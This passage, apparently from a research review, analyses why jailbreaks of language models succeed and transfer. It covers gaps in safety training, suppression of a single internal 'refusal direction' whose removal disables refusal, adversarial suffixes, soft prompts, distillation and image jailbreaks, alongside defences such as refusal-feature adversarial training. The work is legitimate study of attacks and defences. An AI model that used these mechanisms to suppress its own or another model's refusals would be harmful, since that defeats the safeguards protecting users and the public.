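The main objection is that people can assign nearly any jailbreak to one of the two failure modes after it has worked. If the prompt looks ordinary, they can say it set helpfulness against safety, and if it looks odd, they can say safety training didn't cover it. For example, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) classifies optimised prompts under competing objectives, though many of them are gibberish and would fit mismatched generalization just as well.

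*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds two categories to the existing two, one for a lack of robustness to adversarial changes and one for attacks that mix causes. But it attributes the lack of robustness to a shortage of training examples in some harmful areas, which is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization.

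A defender can reply that Wei and colleagues used the two modes to design new attacks, which beat most of the popular ones. The reversed instructions and the neutral greeting were also fair tests, because the altered versions might have worked as well as the originals. These points answer part of the objection, but a useful guide for inventing attacks need not be a correct explanation. The most successful attacks also combined both modes, so their success doesn't show which one mattered. A failed attack would not have counted against the account either, since the researchers could have concluded that safety training happened to cover that attack.

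The account can be tested if someone measures coverage before the attack. Wang and colleagues came close by controlling the training data, but they did not measure how unfamiliar each attack was. Qi and colleagues' version is the easiest to refute because it specifies where in a reply the weakness lies and which change in training should reduce it.

### What the account predicts for jailbreaks

An attack should transfer between models whose safety training has the same gap, even if their designs or representations differ. It should stop working on a model once its developer closes the gap. In the 2023 experiment, one role-play prompt shared online worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. A cipher attack should transfer to any model that can read the cipher and has not learned to refuse harmful requests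 written in it.

Adversarial suffixes fit this account less well. If unfamiliar text were enough to escape safety training, random gibberish should work about as well as an optimised suffix. Shallow safety training is a better explanation, since two models that both rely on starting their response with a refusal share a weakness, but it doesn't predict which strings will exploit that weakness in both. The account also gives no reason why training one model on another's harmless answers, a form of distillation, should make attacks transfer better, so evidence that it does would count against the account.

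One attack should work on many requests, because a gap usually concerns the form of a request rather than its topic. This should also be true when safety training is shallow, because a compliant opening to the response then removes most of the protection, whatever the request. Attacks should succeed less often on topics where developers trained the model to refuse requests in many different forms, and a universal suffix should work on fewer requests when the model has deeper safety training.

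This account makes more definite predictions about scale than the earlier ones. As models grow more capable, an attack that depends on a difficult ability should first fail because the model can't follow it, then succeed once the model can, and fail again only if developers extend safety training to cover it. Attacks based on competing objectives should keep working at every model size unless the training goals change. Attackers who put in more effort should succeed more often by combining techniques in new ways and, if Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold, by using longer prompts. Under those assumptions, the success rate should rise steeply around a certain prompt length, and that length should increase only slowly as developers make the unwanted behaviour rarer.

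## The account from suppression of an internal refusal signal

Gaps in safety training may explain why a model fails to refuse certain requests, but not what changes inside the model when it fails. The suppression account tries to explain that change. As a safety-trained model processes a request, it computes an internal signal, and it refuses if the signal is strong enough. On this view, a jailbreak works by weakening the signal. The request is as harmful as before, and the model may even represent it as harmful, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

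### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, measured such a signal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after each instruction ended, when the model was about to reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

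r = mean activations on harmful instructions − mean activations on harmless instructions.

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for r, so they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Suppose a layer has two units whose average activations are (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length one. The average harmful instruction scores 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 along this direction, and the average harmless one scores −1.6. A jailbreak that moved a harmful request to (2, 3) would lower the request's score to −0.2, which is closer to the harmless average.

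Arditi and colleagues showed that the direction affects whether models refuse requests. When they added it to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

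Llama 2 was a partial exception. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests, but to only 4.4% when the conversation began with the developer's standard instructions, which include safety guidelines. The model evidently had some way of refusing that didn't depend on this direction. The name "refusal direction" also describes only the direction's effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

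They then tested whether a jailbreak weakens the signal, using one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The signal was strong for the plain instructions and stayed strong with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions, apparently because the suffix drew the model's attention away from the request. Unfamiliar gibberish alone was therefore not enough to weaken the signal, though the test covered only one model and one suffix.

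### One direction or several

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. The directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

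However, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal. For example, some directions produced moral objections, and others produced short expressions of confusion. Part of this similarity may come from the strength of the intervention, since any two directions have similar effects once both make a model refuse every request.

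Removing directions showed larger differences. In Gemma, removing the direction for a single category overturned at most 14% of refusals across all categories, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 overturned 81%. In the version of Qwen that Joad and colleagues tested, removing single-category directions overturned between 1% and 74%, and removing the mixture direction overturned 87%. They conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular styles and subjects. Some of their results are hard to reconcile. They also report that removing the direction for safety refusals eliminated most refusals of that kind, but removing the same direction overturned under 2% of refusals in Gemma's mixed test.

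*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also describes several independent directions that can each control refusal. But Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing a single direction sharply increased the share of harmful answers in four models, so the remaining directions evidently did not make up for the loss.

### Registering harm and refusing

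A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because detecting the harm doesn't lead to a refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, separated these steps in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They identified the features that most affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They called the features common to all seven categories "refusal features" and the rest "harm features". The harm features seemed to encode particular kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs.

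Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore seem to help activate the refusal features.

Yeo and colleagues next studied harmful requests disguised as innocent ones. They had a language model restore each request to plain wording and kept the cases where the target model refused the plain version. The table shows how much less active the features were in the disguised version.

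| Features and outcome | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 40% |
| Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, jailbreak failed | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, jailbreak failed | 30% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features fell much further when the jailbreak succeeded. The harm features fell substantially in Gemma but hardly at all in Llama, so Llama still represented most of the harm in the requests it answered. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal separate in certain layers, and suggests that some jailbreaks weaken refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix greatly weakened the refusal direction, but they note an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results are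 possible if harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

### Whether different jailbreaks weaken the same signal

A role-play prompt and a gibberish suffix look very different as text, but they could have a common effect inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four open chat models. For each kind that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. Vectors for different kinds mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

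Subtracting the vector for one kind of jailbreak also blocked the other kinds. Depending on the vector and the model, between 0% and 14% of previously successful attempts still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. A vector computed from gibberish suffixes stopped every attempt, including role-play and other readable jailbreaks, in the three models where it was tested. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether subtracting the vector undid the jailbreaks or made the models refuse everything, as adding Joad and colleagues' directions did. It also left out encoded requests and conversations with several turns.

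Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether an attempt will succeed. On new prompts from the kinds of attack seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models and over 80% in three. They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, on which the probes consistently did better.

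Ball and colleagues changed the activations and measured the effect on behaviour, whereas Kirch and colleagues used the activations to predict behaviour. A probe learns whatever separates successes from failures in its training data, which could include signs of a particular attack's wording. It may then fail on a new attack even if that attack weakens the same refusal signal. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect. Still, their result shows that no simple, general sign of jailbreak success is easy to find with a probe.

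*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly for a shared mechanism. The researchers studied four kinds of attack on three models: optimised suffixes, prompts rewritten by an attacking language model, prompts found by evolutionary search, and hand-written templates. Successful attacks of every kind moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. The researchers then reset the refusal signal to its average value for plain harmful requests and left the rest of the activations unchanged. Success rates fell sharply for all four kinds of attack, and the models' writing did not get worse.

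This experiment is better evidence than blocking attacks with a jailbreak vector, because it restored the signal only to its normal level. Coalson and Hong later found that all six attacks they measured weakened the signal, by up to 83%. These results support the idea that many kinds of jailbreak share a component, but they don't show that it is the whole mechanism. Ball and colleagues measured a harmfulness signal in much the same way as the refusal direction and found that how much a jailbreak lowered the signal did not match how often the jailbreak succeeded. One role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B but lowered the signal comparatively little.

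### Training models to refuse without the signal

If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, a model that learns to refuse without that direction should resist jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Yu and colleagues tested this with refusal-feature adversarial training. They trained models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from the activations in some training passes. Because training changed the direction, they recalculated it every four steps. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same data without removing the direction. Each table cell gives the attack success rate after ordinary refusal training, followed by the rate after refusal-feature training.

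| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 28.3% / 13.3% | 57.5% / 16.6% | 54.7% / 11.6% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 29.1% / 11.5% | 43.4% / 21.8% | 29.5% / 8.8% |
| Evolutionary search | 1.5% / 0.9% | 50.1% / 28.5% | 11.8% / 6.5% |
| Hand-written templates | 7.2% / 5.5% | 15.3% / 6.5% | 9.9% / 9.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 50.8% / 10.4% | 70.0% / 21.1% | 44.2% / 18.8% |

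The last row is unsurprising, since the training included this intervention. The first two rows are a fairer test, and the new training cut the attacks' success rate by about half or more in every model. It did less against hand-written templates, which ordinary training had already made fairly ineffective.

Latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to a model's activations without aiming at the refusal direction, can also protect a model against suffixes. Suffixes had a success rate of only 9.1% against a version of Llama 3 trained this way, but the model gave harmful answers to 45% of requests when the researchers removed the refusal direction. The model still depended on the refusal signal, so the training had presumably made that signal harder to weaken through text.

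Some suffixes still worked after refusal-feature training because they led Llama to answer in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of harmless instructions they used to compute the direction. The result also fits mismatched generalization.

Later evidence on the method is mixed. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. They did test a successor from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens and also trains models to recover from harmful openings. Xie and colleagues reported that it reduced attack success by about 95%. In Coalson and Hong's tests on five models, it lowered the average success rate from 28.4% to 3.3%. Training on harmful openings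 alone lowered the rate to 11.1%, which suggests that removing the direction helps, but most of the difference between the two methods came from one model.

Coalson and Hong's own method tries to give a model several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Average attack success fell to 1.6%, though latent adversarial training did almost as well, at 2.1%.

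Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version that removed only the newest direction in each round, the share rose to 97%. Jailbreaks still weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but none switched off all of them at once. The other five were barely active on any prompt, so the model may also refuse by means that no single direction captures.

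### A rival explanation or a shared step

Some of this evidence is close to circular, since a model that complies has not refused and would be expected to show weak internal signs of refusal. The account is still informative because researchers can measure the signal before the reply begins, and restoring the signal also restores refusal. A jailbreak that worked while the signal stayed at full strength would be evidence against the account.

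This account doesn't explain why a particular string weakens the refusal signal, but each of the other accounts offers an answer. Many small changes might add up along the refusal direction. The string might contain patterns that usually accompany compliance, or activate features that overlap with refusal. Text in an unfamiliar form might never produce a strong signal. Suppression is therefore better understood as a step in many jailbreaks than as a rival to these explanations.

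Safety training may also explain why so much of refusal depends on one direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the direction in a model with about a billion parameters to training on the first token of refusals. Refusals that began the same way concentrated the signal in a few directions, while more varied openings made it harder to remove. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 began nearly all its refusals with one of two stock phrases.

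The signal can also weaken when nobody is attacking the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared hazardous questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. For questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open-ended form, the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and the model almost always picked an answer. The instruction to reply with a letter seems to have caused the change.

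When the researchers switched off the attention heads that most favored the answer letters, the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Choosing a letter and refusing therefore seem to compete, much as in Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3 8B.

### What the account predicts for jailbreaks

A suffix should transfer to a second model if it also weakens that model's refusal signal. As in the account from near-linear behaviour, stronger suffixes should transfer better. Suffixes should also work best on requests that already produce a weak signal. The account doesn't predict which pairs of models will respond to the same suffix, so predicting that requires one of the other accounts. It does predict that suffixes will transfer less often to models trained to refuse in several independent ways, even when a suffix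 greatly weakens one of those models' signals.

One attack should work on many requests and fail more often on those that produce a stronger refusal signal, for the same reasons as in the account from shared dimensions. If refusals share a core, a suffix that weakens it should also reduce refusals unrelated to safety, such as refusing to answer an incomplete question. The account from gaps in safety training gives no particular reason to expect this.

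Under this account, larger models should remain vulnerable as long as their refusals depend on a few directions. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction at every model size they tested, up to 72 billion parameters. The account doesn't predict whether attacks will become easier or harder as models grow. More effort should help an attacker by weakening the refusal signal further, and success should rise sharply once the signal falls below the level that triggers refusal.

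An attack would be much harder if it had to suppress several independent refusal signals. If an attempt had a 30% chance of suppressing each signal, it would have a 2.7% chance of suppressing three. But if one suffix weakens several signals together, as Coalson and Hong found, the extra signals will add less protection.

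## Why attacks found on one model work on another

A jailbreak made for one model can fail on another for two reasons. The second model may respond to the text differently, so the attack does nothing useful. Or the attack may push the second model towards complying, but not far enough to overcome its stronger tendency to refuse. A success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, and studies of transfer seem to disagree partly because they tested different mixtures of the two.

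### How often jailbreaks transfer

The belief that suffixes transfer easily comes from Zou and colleagues (2023), who optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on commercial chatbots. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the suffixes succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users shared.

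Other models were much harder to attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy first reported this in a 2024 preprint, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, published in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They optimised three new suffixes on each of the three sets of source models that had worked best in 2023, then tried them on 13 open models. Some of these models answered harmful requests without any attack, so the researchers subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one.

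The suffixes had some effect on three models that had not undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. On the six models that had, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average gain was close to zero. Two other methods of generating attacks, one of which produces fluent text, gave similar results.

Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But suffixes optimised on the larger version raised the success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. These models seem to resist transferred attacks mainly because they resist suffixes in general, including those optimised on them directly. Preference optimisation may not be the whole reason, since human attackers had also tested several of the six extensively,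 and OpenChat 3.5 resisted suffixes without preference optimisation.

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with the original scoring method and got similar results for the four models in both studies. The early finding therefore held for the models originally tested but did not extend to many others.

Cai and colleagues studied transfer from large models to small ones. They generated about 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and gave them to six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied with the attack method and the model, and sampling more replies per prompt changed them little. Harmless prompts almost never drew an unsafe reply from the small models, while many of the jailbreak prompts drew at least a few. The researchers used this difference to build a filter that tests each prompt on a small model before the large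 one receives it. The comparison is weaker evidence of transfer, because it left out plainly worded harmful requests, which a small model with little safety training may answer without any attack.

### Similarity between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict which models share jailbreaks. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 using a rubric by Souly and colleagues. A prompt's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and the prompt succeeds if its best score reaches 0.5.

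To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each prompt's representation at a layer 80% of the way through the network. For every prompt they listed the 100 others whose representations lay closest to it. The models are similar to the extent that their lists agree:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model.

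If the two lists for a typical prompt share 60 entries, they contain 140 different prompts between them, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Random lists would share about one entry and score about 0.005. The measure depends only on which prompts lie close together, so rotating or uniformly enlarging all of one model's representations doesn't change it. The harmless prompts are meant to keep the models' refusal mechanisms out of the comparison.

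Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. No highly similar pair of models had a low probability, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the probability rose more steadily with similarity.

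Twenty models make 380 pairs if each pair is counted in both directions, but the researchers averaged the two directions, so there are only 190 distinct values. The subset of larger models has six models and 15 distinct pairs, three of which compare versions of Llama 70B with each other. The researchers also used the layer at 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it is.

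The probability also measures how prompts rank, not how often they work. A model that is rarely jailbroken can still score well if the few prompts that work on it were among the strongest on other models. Some dissimilar pairs may score well because certain prompts are weak against almost every model, and those failures can be predicted even if the models have nothing in common. Finally, only a few of the 33 strategies use optimised suffixes, the attacks whose transfer is hardest to explain. Most use readable or encoded prompts, such as role-play, persuasion and ciphers, so the result is weaker evidence about optimised suffixes.

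Scoring ten replies per prompt mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the same model's replies ranged from the minimum score to the maximum. Meade and colleagues judged only one reply to each request, at most 64 tokens long, so they could have recorded an attack as failed when another reply would have been harmful. That probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, though not the near-zero averages on all six preference-optimised models.

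### Making two models more alike

Similar models could share jailbreaks because of something else they have in common, such as the same developer or safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly by distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

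Distillation increased similarity in all three tested pairs of models from different families. The similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen 2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means their neighbour lists went from sharing about 44 of 100 entries to sharing about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling a larger Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because the two had already learned from the same data.

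Transfer improved in all three pairs. As training went on, the prompts that were strong against the student had higher average success against the teacher. The teacher and the set of prompts had not changed, so this gain shows only that success against the student had become a better predictor of which existing prompts would work against the teacher. The researchers also optimised new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes made afterwards did better against the teacher in every comparison. This is stronger evidence because the attacks themselves had become more transferable.

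The experiment covers only three pairs, with one training run for each, and only one type of new attack. It also lacks a comparison with students trained on a third model's answers, which would show whether the gain came from imitating the target. During training, similarity jumped early and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same course. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

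An earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) concludes that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training can't be the only cause. The published version also attributes the transfer of attacks between models to similarities in how those models represent text.

Models that descend from the same parent are a natural example of highly similar models. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on the activations of a publicly available parent model to predict which jailbreaks would also work on versions that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes). For descendants of Llama 2 7B, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even on a descendant they had not seen in training. The parent's activations therefore contain information about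 which attacks will also work on its descendants.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation, based on whether an attack changes a model's input, such as text or pixels, or its internal activations. They hypothesize that attacks on inputs can transfer because models trained on similar data turn the same inputs into similar outputs. They expect attacks on activations to transfer only if the models' internal coordinates are aligned, since each model otherwise has its own.

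They prove a simple version of this. Let a network's output be

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x and w is a list of weights that turns the representation into a number. A second network has the same representations, but rotated, and its weights are rotated to match. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input must then affect both outputs equally.

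A change that raises the output when added to one network's representation can have no effect on another network, even if the two networks give the same output for every input. Suppose the first network's weights w are (3, 4) and its representation of an input is (1, 2), so its output is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. A second network has the same weights and representation rotated by a quarter turn, to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), so its output is still 8 + 3 = 11. The change of length one that most raises the first network's output is (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as the weights and raises the output by 5. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation changes its output by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

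For a random rotation, Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio R as the attack's effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first. R equals the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. Its average is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network the wrong way as the right way. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is

average |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)),

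where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives √(2/12,868), or about 1.2%. The chance that such an attack passes on even a tenth of its effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion. The typical size falls slowly with width, since a model needs four times as many dimensions to halve it, but the chance of passing on any fixed share falls exponentially.

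The half of the proof about inputs follows from its assumption that the two networks compute the same function, because an input that fools one must then fool the other. Separately trained networks agree on most ordinary inputs but may disagree on the strange ones that attackers find. Nakkiran's altered images were attacks on inputs, yet they almost never fooled a newly trained network. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

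The experiments, which go beyond the proof, used ten image classifiers of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Each attack sought a single change that would make images from one class look like another to the classifiers. Changes to the pixels worked on new networks about as well as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to an inner layer worked on the attacked networks but rarely on others. The occasional exceptions were at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged as much. Larger changes to the inner layer worked better on the attacked network but no better on others.

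In language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, lists of 80 vectors that enter the model directly in place of tokens. They optimised each soft prompt to make one model comply with harmful requests, then tried it on other models of the same width, because the vectors have to fit. Across eight models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the soft prompts were overwhelmingly ineffective on any model except the one attacked. Their strength on the attacked model also varied considerably between runs, which the researchers say limits their conclusions.

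Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with about 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 models including the original. Attacks found on one of these models consistently worked on others, often equally well. The cosine similarity between two copies' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. These figures agree with the proof that an attack on representations transfers only if the two models use nearly the same coordinates.

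### Images that jailbreak one model at a time

Some language models also accept pictures. In many open ones, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that the language model can process along with the text. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models, so one might expect jailbreak images to transfer too.

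In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) attacked and tested more than 40 vision-language models and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred. Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, across many different requests, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once did not help. The image could jailbreak all eight, after about as much optimisation as a single model needed, but it still failed on every model outside the group.

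They then tested pairs of models so similar that attacks ought to transfer. When models started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for one raised the share of output that was both harmful and helpful on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model attacked. Images also partly worked on later versions of the same model, but less well as training continued. Images did not transfer between models that started identically but had their parts trained in a different order. Attacking a larger group of models closely related to the target did produce images that worked on it.

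Gupta and colleagues attribute these failures to the projector. Each model has its own, so the same pixels become unrelated vectors in different language models, and an attack through the image behaves like an attack on representations. They compared how different models represented the same test pictures just after the projector and found no two that were similar.

They tested the explanation in two ways. First, without using any images, they optimised text suffixes on two of 16 vision-language models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success on these 14 ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the language model inside belonged to the same family. The type of image encoder made little difference. Second, they skipped the projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred between the models tested.

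Classifying an image as an attack on representations could seem like a way to save the hypothesis, since pixels count as inputs when the target is an image classifier. The second test reduces this concern considerably, because removing the supposed obstacle could have failed to restore transfer, but it succeeded. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls alignment between models' internal geometries the deciding mechanism, where the first version had called it only one sufficient condition. The later version also attributes the success of text attacks to a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. That seems too strong for models from different families, which share written text but can have different tokenizers. Meade and colleagues could not optimise one suffix on Llama 2 and Gemma together because the two models' tokenizers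 differ.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

Angell and colleagues attribute the transfer of text attacks to shared representations. Gupta and colleagues appear to contradict them, since they attribute it to similar outputs and think internal geometry matters mainly for attacks on representations.

Part of the conflict arises because "similar representations" can mean either that two models arrange text in much the same pattern or that they also use similar coordinates. A rotated copy of a network keeps all its neighbour lists, so the measure used by Angell and colleagues would give the pair a perfect score of 1 and predict, as the proof does, that text attacks transfer. Cosine similarity, which Gupta and colleagues use, would be close to zero for the same pair and correctly predict that soft prompts won't transfer. Gupta and colleagues' data show that independently developed models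 can also arrange text similarly while using unrelated coordinates. The models' cosine similarities were all below 0.05, but they scored between about 0.4 and 0.99 on a second measure that ignores rotation.

Researchers still disagree about whether text attacks transfer because two models represent text similarly or because they give similar answers, whatever happens inside them. Distillation can't settle this, because training a student model on a teacher's answers changes both the student's answers and its representations. The second explanation is also only useful if it refers to similar answers on ordinary prompts, since including answers to jailbreak prompts would merely restate that jailbreaks transfer.

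Training two students from the same teacher could test whether shared representations or similar answers cause transfer. The first student would learn to match the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, with a penalty to keep its neighbour lists different from the teacher's. The second would learn to match the teacher's neighbour lists but keep answering in its own way. If shared representations cause transfer, suffixes made on the second student should work better on the teacher; if similar answers cause it, suffixes made on the first should. Rotating a model's representations would not separate the two explanations, because it changes neither the neighbour lists nor the answers.

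The training might fail because a student that matches the teacher's answers closely enough may be unable to keep different neighbour lists. That failure would be informative, since the two explanations would then describe the same thing from inside and outside the model. An easier first step would use the 20 models that Angell and colleagues have already tested. Researchers could measure how similarly each pair of models answers harmless prompts, then check whether neighbour lists still predict transfer among pairs whose answers are equally similar.

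### How the five accounts fare

The table compares the accounts with four findings. "Predicted" means the finding follows from the account as it stood before the experiment. "Fits" means the account allows the finding but would also have allowed its opposite.

| Account | Stronger attacks transfer better | Similar models share attacks | Imitating harmless answers raises transfer | Image jailbreaks rarely transfer |
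|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dimension and near-linearity | Predicted | Fits | No prediction | Fits |
| Brittle patterns in the data | No prediction | Predicted | Predicted | Counts against |
| Features sharing dimensions | No prediction | Predicted | Fits | Fits |
| Gaps in safety training | No prediction | Fits | Counts against | No prediction |
| Suppressed refusal signal | Predicted | Fits | Fits | Fits |

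The geometrical account deserves credit for predicting the link between an attack's strength and how well it transfers, which Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implied long before anyone tested it on jailbreaks. The account requires the two models to share at least part of the harmful direction. When they didn't, as with attacks on inner layers of image classifiers, the attacks grew stronger without transferring better. The patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* worked across several image networks, so those networks evidently shared such directions, but the account doesn't predict which language models will.

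The brittle-patterns account implies that models share attacks when they have learned similar patterns from data, including from each other's outputs, and that their design should matter less. As it implies, distillation between models from different families increased transfer. The match isn't perfect, because a brittle sign of compliance has to distinguish requests a model answers from those it refuses, and the student saw the teacher's answers but not its refusals. Still, of the five accounts, this one gave the most specific prediction about which models would share attacks, and the distillation test did not refute it.

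The shared-patterns account has difficulty explaining the results with images. Models that share an image encoder or a language model should have learned many of the same brittle patterns, as image classifiers do, yet image jailbreaks found on one model almost never worked on another. Transfer was only partial even between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. The account gave no reason beforehand to expect images to behave differently from text, though a defender could explain the difference afterward: jailbreak images may resemble Nakkiran's examples, which exploit peculiarities of one network instead of patterns in the data.

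Shared dimensions explain this better. Stevinson and colleagues' toy models shared between 5% and 98% of their attacks, depending on how tightly the training data constrained the arrangement of features. If training allows a projector many different arrangements, image attacks should rarely transfer, though nobody has measured how much the arrangement can vary. The account also predicts the success of a similarity measure that ignores rotation. The distance between two representations depends only on the strengths of their features and the overlaps between those features, so models with the same features and overlaps would have the same neighbour lists. But different features can also produce similar lists, so the test is indirect.

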